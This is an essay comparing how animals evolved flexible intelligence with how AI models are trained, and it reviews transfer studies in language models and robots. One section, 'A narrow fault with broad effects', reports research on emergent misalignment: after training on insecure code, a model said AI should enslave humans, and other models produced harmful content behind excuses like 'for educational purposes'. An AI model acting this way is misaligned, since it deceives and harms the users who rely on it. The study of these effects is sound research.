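Neurons require more resources in some animals than in others. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues published neuron counts for 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds (the group that includes crows) had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight, with a large share of the birds' neurons in the pallium. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, but its pallium contains roughly 1.2 billion neurons, similar to the number in the cortex of some monkeys with much heavier brains. Bird neurons are small and close together, which keeps the brain light enough for flight.

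Bird neurons also seem to use less energy. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues reported in 2022 that a pigeon's neurons each use about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron. If the same is true of ravens, the roughly 2.2 billion neurons in a raven's brain use about as much glucose as 700 million mammalian ones. Possible reasons include the short distances between bird neurons and birds' high body temperature.

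Szegedi and colleagues argue that human brains have their own ways of saving energy. They studied a type of inhibitory neuron that fires very fast and uses a lot of energy. In humans, 60–80% of these neurons have some insulation along their output fibres, compared with about 25–40% in mice, and the human neurons also leak less electric charge. Both features should save energy, though the researchers infer this from the cells' structure and electrical behaviour rather than from measurements of energy use.

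A crow's neurons each use little energy, which helps explain how it can sustain so many. It doesn't explain why crows have so many, since pigeons' neurons also use little energy and pigeons aren't notable problem-solvers. A crow also has to grow its brain, which it does while its parents feed it. *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring*, from the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, notes that a large brain needs especially much energy relative to a young animal's weight. It reports that the largest brains for a given body size occur in lineages that both keep their bodies warm and produce large young.

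### The octopus as a hard case

An octopus has neither of these advantages. It is cold-blooded, and its hatchlings are usually tiny and get no food from their parents. Yet it grows a nervous system of around 500 million neurons, and many species live only a year or two. Like Burkart and colleagues, Isler and van Schaik think that a large brain won't evolve in an animal that is likely to die early whatever it does. They call this the life-history filter, and it seems to rule out a large brain in the octopus.

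The octopus is less puzzling when we compare proportional changes in survival. Suppose a female lays 100,000 eggs and on average two of the young survive to breed. If supporting a larger nervous system meant laying 10% fewer eggs, two in every 90,000 would have to survive to keep the population steady, which is an 11% improvement in the chance of survival. An ape that had 10% fewer young would need the same proportional improvement. A short life with many offspring therefore doesn't in itself make a larger nervous system less worthwhile, as long as behaviour affects which young survive.

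It may also help that most young octopuses die when they are very small, before they have spent much energy growing a brain. Those that reach the seafloor may gain a lot from finding food and hiding well. Since an octopus typically breeds only once, it also doesn't need a body that lasts for decades.

But this also applies to many other sea animals, including many fish that never became as flexible. It explains how an octopus could sustain its nervous system, but not why octopuses in particular evolved one. Basava and colleagues found that cephalopods living on the seafloor have larger brains, which suggests that plentiful food was part of the reason.

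### Whether intelligence helps a lineage to last

These costs fall on individual animals and their young. Klotz asks whether general intelligence helps a whole lineage to survive, and concludes that nobody has shown that it does. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Studies of other mass extinctions emphasise how widely a group had spread, and intelligence does not appear among the factors that helped. Klotz adds that humans have existed for only about 300,000 years and are the only species to have created threats to their own existence, such as nuclear weapons.

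Some evidence suggests that intelligence still helps individuals. Klotz cites Sol and colleagues (2007), who found that bird species with relatively larger brains have lower death rates in the wild. Madden and colleagues reviewed studies of individual animals and found similar evidence. Their statistical model gave a 43% chance that a test of the link between cognition and survival would find a significant effect, compared with 9% for reproduction. We would expect roughly this pattern if intelligence keeps animals alive but leaves less energy for young. However, none of the studies measured reproduction over an animal's whole life, so they could have missed benefits that build up over the years.

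A trait can help individuals and still endanger their species. Klotz also cites Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016), who found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters. The gray ceiling predicts this. But the finding concerns species living alongside humans, who hunt animals and clear their habitat faster than slow breeders can recover. It may apply less to large-brained mammals that lived before there were people.

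Klotz's comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker. It compares a long-lived lineage of many species with a single species, *Homo sapiens*, though the vertebrate lineage that led to humans is also hundreds of millions of years old. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are famous because they lasted, and the list leaves out the many simple species that died out. Lineweaver found the same fault in lists of clever animals. The evidence from mass extinctions has a similar gap, because researchers who did not test whether intelligence mattered could not have found that it did.

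Even if Klotz is right about lineages, natural selection can still favour intelligence, because it acts mainly on differences between individuals, regardless of what later happens to the lineage. But early extinction could be another reason why clever animals are rare at any one time. There is little sign of it so far outside the human line. Dolphins, for instance, have had large brains for about 20 million years.

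### Hard to produce or seldom worth the cost

Kawecki gives two possible reasons why most species don't learn better than they do. They may lack the genetic variation to evolve better learning, or they may have it but would lose more than they gained from it. His flies support the second reason. Ordinary flies already had the variation, since their learning soon improved once experimenters selected for it. Brain size in guppies also responded quickly to breeding. For modest improvements, then, what a species would lose is a better explanation than any difficulty in evolving them.

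No breeding experiment has spanned the gap between a fly that remembers a smell and a crow that builds a tool. Some of the steps between them may be hard to evolve. Even if no single step is hard, the energy and time that greater ability requires can prevent it from evolving, because every intermediate animal has to do at least as well as its rivals. A much larger brain might eventually be worth its energy, but selection won't produce it if a slightly larger one leaves an animal with fewer surviving young. Either obstacle could make general ability rare, so we can't tell from its rarity alone which one is responsible.

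General ability takes energy and time and leaves animals with fewer offspring, which helps to explain why flexible animals are rare. These demands do not show how broad the animals' abilities are, because a narrow ability can also take a lot of energy and time. If they are the main reason general ability is rare, its rarity is little evidence about AI systems, whose developers can spend heavily on computing for years before a system earns anything back.

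## How training an AI system differs from evolving an animal

An animal's abilities come from natural selection, which shaped its genes over many generations, and from what it learns during its own life. A language model's abilities come only from training, so anyone who argues from animals to AI has to decide which of these two processes training resembles. The argument for broad transfer holds only if training resembles whatever made animals flexible, and what that means depends on whether training is compared to natural selection or to an animal's learning.

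### Three ways to match training with biology

Training could correspond to evolution, to learning within a lifetime, or partly to each. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, leans towards evolution because he thinks most animal behaviour is inborn. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, for example, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. A colt walks within hours of birth. By contrast, one network that answered questions about pictures needed more than ten million examples with correct answers. A child would need an answer every three seconds, day and night, for a year to receive as many. Zador concludes that training has to find regularities that animals partly inherit, and that "supervised evolution" describes it about as accurately as "supervised learning".

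If training is like evolution, a newly trained model is like a newborn animal and its skills are like instincts. Instincts can be elaborate but inflexible, so we would expect the model to do well on problems that were common in training and badly on others, unless training had also produced a way of learning. Language models have something like this, called in-context learning, in which they pick up a pattern from the text they are given without any change to their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. On this view, the right test of generality is how well a trained model adapts to an unfamiliar problem during a single task.

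Hannun's *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) instead compares ordinary machine learning to the learning an animal does within its lifetime. Evolution then corresponds to AI research itself, in which successful network designs and training methods persist from one paper or program to the next. A trained model corresponds to an adult animal, so the trap-tube and matching experiments become the nearest comparison. Based on those experiments, we would expect near transfer to be common and far transfer to be rare. But an untrained network has much less built into it than a newborn's brain. Hannun points out that evolution had about a billion times as long as an individual has to learn, although a year of evolution and a year of learning don't involve the same amount of computation.

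Karpathy (2025) points out in *Animals vs Ghosts* that a zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could never learn by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution gave the zebra a good starting point, and pretraining, which he calls "our crappy evolution", gives one to a model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then correspond to what an animal learns during its life. If this mapping is right, later training should work quickly and generalize widely where pretraining has provided a good starting point, and be slow or narrow elsewhere. The model that improved at several computer tasks within ten steps of command-line training fits this prediction well.

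The mixed mapping seems the most useful of the three because it treats the stages of training separately, and those stages behave differently. It still leaves open how similar pretraining is to evolution.

### Whether evolution passes on knowledge

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel objected to comparing pretraining with evolution. He said that evolution gives an animal a way to find knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself.

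Zador's arithmetic supports the first half of this. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold about six billion bits. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections, and specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits. A full wiring diagram would need

$$10^{14}\times 37=3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

or about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Genes can therefore contain only rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it favours rules that are useful for many purposes. The parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing have quite similar wiring, for instance. The limit may even be an advantage, since genomes can grow much larger than ours. A lungfish's is more than 40 times the size.

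Models have no bottleneck as narrow as the genome. All the weights from pretraining carry over into later training, and a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the human genome. That leaves room for many separate facts and procedures where a genome would need a general rule. But pretraining also compresses its data. Patel estimated that a model of this size in Meta's Llama 3 family stored only about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion words and word fragments it processed. A model can't memorise most of its training text at that rate, so it benefits from finding rules that cover many cases. Both evolution and training therefore favour general rules, but the pressure is probably weaker in training.

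Karpathy replied to Patel that pretraining both stores knowledge and builds general procedures, such as those behind in-context learning. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too much and do poorly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of it and keep what he calls a "cognitive core". If this worked, it would show that models have more general ability than their behaviour shows now. However, knowledge and general ability may be hard to separate, since knowing a lot of algebra is part of being good at new algebra problems.

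### Pope's criticism and the role of culture

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) rejects an evolutionary argument for a "sharp left turn", in which training creates an inner process that gains abilities much faster than training itself can add them. Some people predict such a turn because human civilisation developed in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. In a passage quoted in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Pope argues that animals learn throughout their lives, but everything they have learned is lost when their generation dies, and differences in reproduction then change the species only slightly. A model's training, by contrast, stores each improvement in the weights, and the next step starts from there.

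In Patel's summary of Pope, people seem to have had modern minds 60,000 years ago but took up farming only about 10,000 years ago. In between, they had to build a culture that could accumulate knowledge across generations. AI models get that knowledge from the start, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that Pope's account is partly misleading about evolutionary history. Animals pass some things on without genes, as when parents teach their young or beavers leave dams behind. These are exceptions, but none copies the connections in a parent's brain into its offspring, which is roughly what happens when a developer continues training an existing model.

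Pope's argument about how fast AI will progress also matters for generality. If people owe much of their range of abilities to culture, a general brain was not enough by itself to make them so capable. A language model has access to the written part of that culture. Comparing it with a crow that has learned alone for a few years therefore mixes differences in the learner with differences in what it was given to learn from.

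### Learning from one species

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. When a model solves an equation by a textbook method, its similarity to a human mathematician is more like homology than convergence, because the model got the method from people. Adding language models to the list of apes, crows and octopuses would therefore count the human case twice. Similarities between language models are also weak evidence of convergence, because the models have this human source in common.

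Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks training language models on human text is the wrong way to build intelligence. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told Patel that these models learn what a person would say, while animals learn from what happens when they act. He thinks someone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top. He wants systems that learn continually from the results of their own actions.

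Dolphins have copied one another's actions on request, and bumblebees have learned from watching a trained bee, so Sutton goes too far when he says that animals have no basic learning process of imitation. Karpathy more carefully says that animals may watch a demonstration but nobody dictates each movement, whereas pretraining corrects a model at every word.

Reinforcement learning makes models less dependent on people, because their own attempts can lead to methods that nobody wrote down. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go without any human games, is a much better candidate for an independent origin than a language model is. But Karpathy points out that Go is a simple, closed world. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that a later program, MuZero, was a general method for training specialists, with a separate network for each game. Sutton answered that its designers had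 never tried to make one agent for all the games. That is fair, but the history still fits poorly with the expectation that AI will repeat what happened in animals, because these programs learned mainly from their own experience and were narrow, while the systems with the widest abilities began by imitating people.

Human text also covers far more subjects than any animal's way of life, including contract law and organic chemistry. Some of it contains examples of transfer, such as a physicist explaining how an idea from one field solved a problem in another, so a model might learn from people how to transfer ideas. The variety of subjects is a better reason to expect wide competence than to expect transfer. Sutton complains that nobody can tell how well language models generalise without knowing what they have already seen.

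### Goals that people choose

Animals that leave more young become more common, and what it takes to do so changes as their rivals and prey evolve. Nobody sets this goal, whereas developers choose what a model's training rewards. In his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists imitating human text, solving chosen problems and pleasing users as things that training rewards. He expects models trained this way to have more uneven abilities than animals, because an animal faces many kinds of task and can die if it fails any of them.

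Natural selection penalizes a single serious weakness much more than an average score does. Suppose an animal must survive ten dangers and handles each one correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of surviving them all is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Another animal handles nine of the dangers perfectly and always fails the tenth. It also averages 90%, but it always dies. If a developer tested two models with the same two patterns of results and scored them by their averages, they would tie.

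Natural selection makes an animal dependable only against dangers it actually meets. A crow loses nothing by being unable to spell, so its dependability within its own way of life tells us little about what it can do elsewhere. Among the animals tested so far, the correlations between different abilities are mostly low. AI training is under some of the same pressure as evolution, because companies work on weaknesses that embarrass them.

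Sutton has a more basic objection to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. He says that when several solutions would work on the training data, nothing in the procedure favours one that generalises well. When networks do generalise, he says, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. This objection does not separate training from evolution, because natural selection favours a general solution only when that solution does better, or takes fewer resources, in the conditions that animals already face. Sutton also defines generalisation narrowly. If only one method solves all the problems of a certain kind, he doesn't count finding it as generalising. It would count for the argument about transfer, since a model that found the method on some problems could use it on the rest.

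### Sutskever's comparison with people

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI before starting Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first. He suspects that companies make this worse by designing reinforcement learning around the published tests they want to score well on.

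Sutskever accepts that evolution might explain why people learn faster than AI systems in tasks that rely on sight and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, for example, but they start with excellent vision. He doubts that evolution explains how people learn mathematics and programming, because both are too recent for it to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have some better general way of learning, which AI researchers could in principle reproduce.

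That inference is plausible but not certain. A recent skill can use old abilities. Crows and monkeys have neurons that respond to particular numbers, so some of the groundwork for arithmetic is much older than arithmetic. Human students also have teachers, textbooks and exercises that earlier generations improved. Sutskever's comparison concerns how people and models learn, not how much they can do. He agreed with Patel that models already exceeded the average person at language, mathematics and programming. Their results in these fields have improved much since, but we can't tell from results alone whether models now learn more efficiently or have just had more training.

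Sutskever sees similarities between pretraining and both evolution and childhood, but he thinks neither is a close match. A fifteen-year-old has met only a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, yet seems to understand what they know more deeply. Evolution may also equip people with emotions in a way that training on text does not. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions may give people an early sense of whether they are on the right track, which would help with almost any task. He allows that a model might acquire something similar from pretraining.

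### Computing once and copying many times

Every crow has to grow its own brain and feed it. Developers train a model once and can then copy it. Sutton considers this a huge advantage of digital intelligence, since every child has to learn about the world from the beginning. It also changes whether a wide range of abilities is worth paying for. If adding a skill to a model costs *F* in training, and each use of the skill costs *m* to run, the average cost over *n* uses is

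$$\frac{F}{n}+m$$

Suppose the training costs $10 million and each use costs one cent.

| Number of uses (invented example) | Training cost per use | Total cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000.01 |
| 1 million | $10 | $10.01 |
| 1 billion | $0.01 | $0.02 |

Every crow has to grow its own brain, and the billionth brain takes as much food to grow as the first. A trained model can be copied without repeating the training, so developers can give it skills that most of its users will never need. An animal that grew brain tissue for skills it never used would usually lose out to its rivals.

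Some of the limit remains because a model may need to be larger to hold more skills, and a larger model costs more to run on every task, much as a larger brain uses more energy even when the animal is doing something easy. Rare skills are also expensive. In the first row of the table, each use would have to be worth more than $10,000, so a developer would leave the skill out unless the model picked it up from other training at no extra cost.

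Because trained systems are cheap to copy, developers can more easily afford to give them a wide range of abilities, but this could weaken the pressure to develop a general mechanism. In Dridi and Lehmann's model, animals evolved learning because they had too little memory to store an inborn response to every challenge. A developer with a large budget can pay to train a system on many subjects and store all the results. That system might be able to do almost anything people ask, yet transfer little between subjects.

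### A body and a continuous life

Animals keep learning throughout their lives, whereas most language models have fixed weights once people start using them. Erden (2025) writes in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that this is hard to change because a network that trains on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned before. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn them if it trains on them together. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but the amount of old material keeps growing.

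Erden's claim that current methods "completely obliterate" existing knowledge is too strong for language models. The copy of Qwen that learned mathematics by imitation lost some skills but improved at science questions. Still, losing skills this way is a kind of negative transfer that would be dangerous for an animal, such as a crow that forgot how to find food whenever it learned to use a new tool.

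Sutton thinks continual learning is essential because the world is too big for anyone to teach everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients like and how a particular company works. Karpathy points out that models can do some of this through in-context learning or by keeping written notes. He compares the information in a model's context to working memory, and what it learned in training to a hazy recollection of something it read a year ago. Notes let a model use new information, but they don't improve its underlying skills the way practice would.

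*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* argues that organisms have to be flexible partly because their own parts keep changing. It describes flatworms whose heads fall apart in water containing barium. The worms grow new heads that work despite the barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes, although their ancestors had probably never met this problem. A model runs on reliable hardware, so it doesn't face the same pressure to be flexible. It also has much less data about the physical world to learn from because, as Erden notes, no record of physical actions matches the internet's record of language.

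The lack of a body has held AI back less than some people expected. In 2019 Zador thought neural networks were far from matching a four-year-old's language and reasoning, and he recommended trying to match a mouse first. He argued that so-called general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, so only a machine built much like a brain could have it. Language models have since reached expert level in several fields without matching a mouse. This shows that animals' route to reasoning isn't the only one, which weakens both optimistic and pessimistic predictions about AI that are based on animals.

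Karpathy has become more positive about AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. In October 2025 he told Patel that they lacked continual learning, among other things, and that fixing their problems would take about a decade. In June 2026, in a comment on Claude Fable 5 quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". This praise for what models can do doesn't conflict with his view of how they differ from animals. According to a set of notes also titled *Animals vs Ghosts*, he repeated the contrast in a 2026 talk. In the original essay, he had allowed that further training might make models more like animals, or even less like them.

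### Evolving agents under natural problems

If these differences matter, researchers could try to remove them. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) proposes putting simple agents in a simulated world with problems like those in nature. The paper argues explicitly from convergent evolution. Eyes evolved separately at least fifty times, and elephants, dolphins and humans seem to have evolved friendship and grief separately in response to social life. Agents that face the same problems might therefore develop similar abilities. Researchers would compare the agents' behaviour with that of real animals, work out which simplification caused any mismatch, and try again.

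Simulating both evolution and learning takes a great deal of computation. Abrantes and colleagues avoid part of this by rewarding each agent directly for the survival of its genes, including the copies in its relatives, so that learning can take the place of evolution. In two simple simulated worlds, their agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. This is evidence that the method is efficient, but the tests were too simple to show whether it leads to general intelligence.

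The proposed agents would be a much more independent case than a language model, because they would not learn from human text. But if researchers keep changing the simulation until the agents behave like animals, the match will be weak evidence of convergence. Research on grid cells had the same problem when designers adjusted the training signals until the expected patterns appeared. A better test would fix the simulated world in advance, vary only how many kinds of problems it contains, and then give the agents new kinds of problems.

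## How far learned capabilities transfer in trained AI systems

Researchers already run a simpler version of this test on language models. They train separate copies of one pretrained model on different subjects, then compare each copy's scores on the other subjects with the original model's scores. The copies start with the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the extra training or chance. Comparing finished products from different companies is much less informative because they differ in nearly every way.

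### Measuring transfer

Huan and colleagues, who trained copies of Qwen on mathematics, compare the average gain on outside tests with the average gain in mathematics. For a group of *n* tests, the average gain is

$$\Delta R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\frac{\text{after}_b-\text{before}_b}{\text{before}_b}$$

and their transferability index is $100\times\Delta R_{\text{outside}}/\Delta R_{\text{maths}}$. If the mathematics scores rose, a positive index means that the outside scores rose too.

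The index can be very misleading when the starting score is low. The researchers also trained a third copy, on shorter worked answers, and its index for other kinds of reasoning was +741.5, about nine times that of the copy trained with reinforcement learning. Nearly all of that figure came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. Without that test, the index would be about −25, because the copy improved at science but got worse at programming and medical questions.

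A jump that large after training on mathematics is suspicious. A pretrained model has learned to continue text, so it can lose marks by answering in a form that the scoring program can't read, and almost any further training may fix that. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), which trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, checked for this effect with school-level word problems. The original model already answered these in the right form and scored 83%. Imitating worked examples left the score at about 82%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 88%, so the five-point gain probably reflects better reasoning.

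Pretraining makes it hard to say what is new to a model. The training text is enormous and mostly unpublished, so a skill that seems to have transferred may be one the model had already partly learned. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which other researchers rewarded models at random or for wrong answers, and mathematics scores still rose. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out ability the models already had. The effect was strong in Qwen models and much weaker in some other families, which is a problem because most of the studies below use Qwen.

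Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own small models on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In one experiment, the pretraining data included problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story, but any problems in a second kind had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally. When the second kind had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models still failed to transfer their skill to it. When it had made up 1%, they succeeded, even on the longest problems.

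In another of their experiments, the researchers pretrained models on problems of up to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning made the models right more often on the first attempt, but they solved no more problems than before when allowed 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems, of 11 to 14 operations, extended what the models could solve, even to problems of 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning can therefore add new abilities as well as make existing ones more reliable, if the training problems are only slightly beyond what the model can already solve.

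### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In the trap-tube experiments, researchers changed a problem after an animal had learned it. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, did much the same with an openly available model that can read text and pictures. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model first gave compass directions and later had to say "left" or "right". The instructions stated the new rule each time.

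| Score under the changed rule | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After imitating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, with pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

This is near transfer, and the imitating model failed at it. But its fall from 80.8% to 1.3% seems to reflect a rigid habit more than a lost ability. A model that kept answering "north" when the rule called for "left" would get almost every step wrong, however well it understood the route. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked only after some imitation training had stabilized the format of the model's answers.

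Several later studies dispute the slogan in the earlier paper's title. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, which here means training a model to imitate examples.) *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that imitation can match or beat reinforcement learning if the examples are suitable. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained models on their mathematics examples for one pass, as in earlier studies, and got the same weak transfer. When they continued for eight passes, scores on many of the tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they began. In the larger of their two main Qwen models, the score for programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, for graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and for following instructions from 64.2% to 68.9%.

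Ren and colleagues also trained the same model on nothing but long worked solutions to Countdown, another number game. This raised its programming score to 43.8% and its science score to 53.0%, though its score for following instructions fell slightly. The game involves no programming or science, but its solutions include false starts, backtracking and checking, which are useful in both. When they instead trained the model on varied mathematics problems with this visible reasoning cut out, it gained less, reaching 40.3% in programming and 48.3% in science. The model seems to have carried over a way of working from the game rather than its content. A smaller model gained much less from the game, and they suggest that weaker models copy the length of the reasoning without learning what makes it useful.

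Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that earlier comparisons gave models trained by imitation much less to learn from. Reinforcement learning typically produces eight attempts at each problem, while a model trained by imitation sees one correct answer. When trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, the imitation model came close to the reinforcement learning model on general reasoning. With 138,000 attempts, most of them wrong, it caught up. Imitation training on a mixture of sources then did better than reinforcement learning. However, 90% of that mixture came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the imitation model may have inherited part of its advantage from that model.

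Part of the original gap may again come from answer format. One of the twelve general tests in Hou and colleagues' study offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing should score about 10%. The starting model scored 9.2%, and a copy trained to imitate a larger model scored 1.1%, which is so far below chance that lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain it. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. This test alone accounts for about three of the ten points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

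The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning matters less for transfer than it seemed to in early 2025. Imitation transfers badly when training is short and uses answers without reasoning, but long training on good worked reasoning can transfer about as well as reinforcement learning.

### Which subjects help which

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. The logic problems are puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

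| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics improved by a similar amount whatever the model trained on, but logic improved a great deal only with logic training. Transfer to science is harder to judge. The science test has four choices per question, so guessing gets 25%, and the model started at around 10%. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing, and its nine-point gain could come entirely from learning to answer in the expected form. Only the copy trained on science, at 36.9%, scored well above guessing.

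Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger Qwen models, using 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects. They improved substantially at logic, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) only when trained on the subject itself. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think this is because pretraining covers the first three subjects heavily and the others lightly. They couldn't check this by inspecting the pretraining data, but the experiments with zoo and school problems make the explanation more believable.

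According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improves mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics does, but training on mathematics does not improve chat to a similar degree. Improving on open-ended requests required a reward model (a second model that rates answers), and the gains grew as the training requests became more open-ended. If chat training can raise mathematics scores that much, the model probably had the mathematical ability already.

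Training a model on one subject can also make it worse at another. In the four-subject study, a model that learned science and then mathematics fell from 38.3% to 25.4% on the science test, while one that learned them in the opposite order reached 40.8%. A model that learned science, mathematics and logic in that order scored 27.0% in science and 63.8% in logic, compared with 40.0% and 95.4% when the three subjects were mixed. The difficulty of the training problems also affects performance on other subjects. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept mainly the harder mathematics problems, one competition score rose from 52.1% to 58.4%, but the score on a fairly easy programming test dropped from 82.3% to 73.1%.

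### A narrow fault with broad effects

Dispositions learned in training can transfer to new tasks, as skills can. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

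Training on secure code did not produce this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for teaching, so the flawed code is not enough by itself. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples seem to imply. Although the transfer was unusually broad, it was still stronger when the question resembled the training examples, for instance when it asked for an answer in the form of code.

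Other models show the effect much less reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve openly available models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They also point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions picked for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Betley and colleagues concluded from one Qwen model that stopping the training early would not be a simple fix, but in five of Schreiber and Goldstein's seven affected runs, stopping early prevented the effect and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. The cause of the effect is still in dispute, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

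A disposition plausibly spreads widely because it is relevant to every answer. Every response is more or less helpful, but most don't require algebra. If so, changing one widely used part of the model would affect all its answers, and the experiment would be poor evidence that skills spread equally far. Useful training can also have such side effects. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, models that learned long mathematical reasoning became more likely to produce harmful content on request, after generating excuses such as "for educational purposes".

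### From one robot body to another

In robotics, capabilities often have to transfer to a different body. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a model that learned from demonstrations on a robot arm with six joints and then controlled a different arm with seven. Its average success rate over six tasks fell only slightly, from 63.9% to 62.2%. The model specifies the gripper's position and angle rather than how to bend each joint, so most of the difference between the arms doesn't affect it.

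This common format seems to be decisive. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a robot attempted four tasks that nobody had demonstrated on it, such as stacking blocks. The model had seen related but not identical tasks on another kind of robot. It succeeded 55.0% of the time, while two versions without the full common format succeeded 7.5% and 12.5% of the time. Barton and Barrett argued that one can't separate an animal's thinking from its body. Engineers have designed such a separation here, but only for robots that all pick things up with a gripper, so we can't infer much about animals with very different bodies, such as octopuses.

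Pooling data from many robots helps mainly where data are scarce. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a dataset from 22 robots covering 527 skills. A model trained on it beat the original methods in four of five cases with little data, but where data were plentiful it did not beat a model trained for the particular robot. *GraspGen-X* (2026) notes that general robot models still do not perform strongly on completely new hardware or tasks without further training.

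### Broad capability in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the figure was 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of a publicly available model. That model scored 89.3% on a test of operating a computer, 74.2% on very difficult academic questions with the help of tools, and 64.9% on simulated robot tasks.

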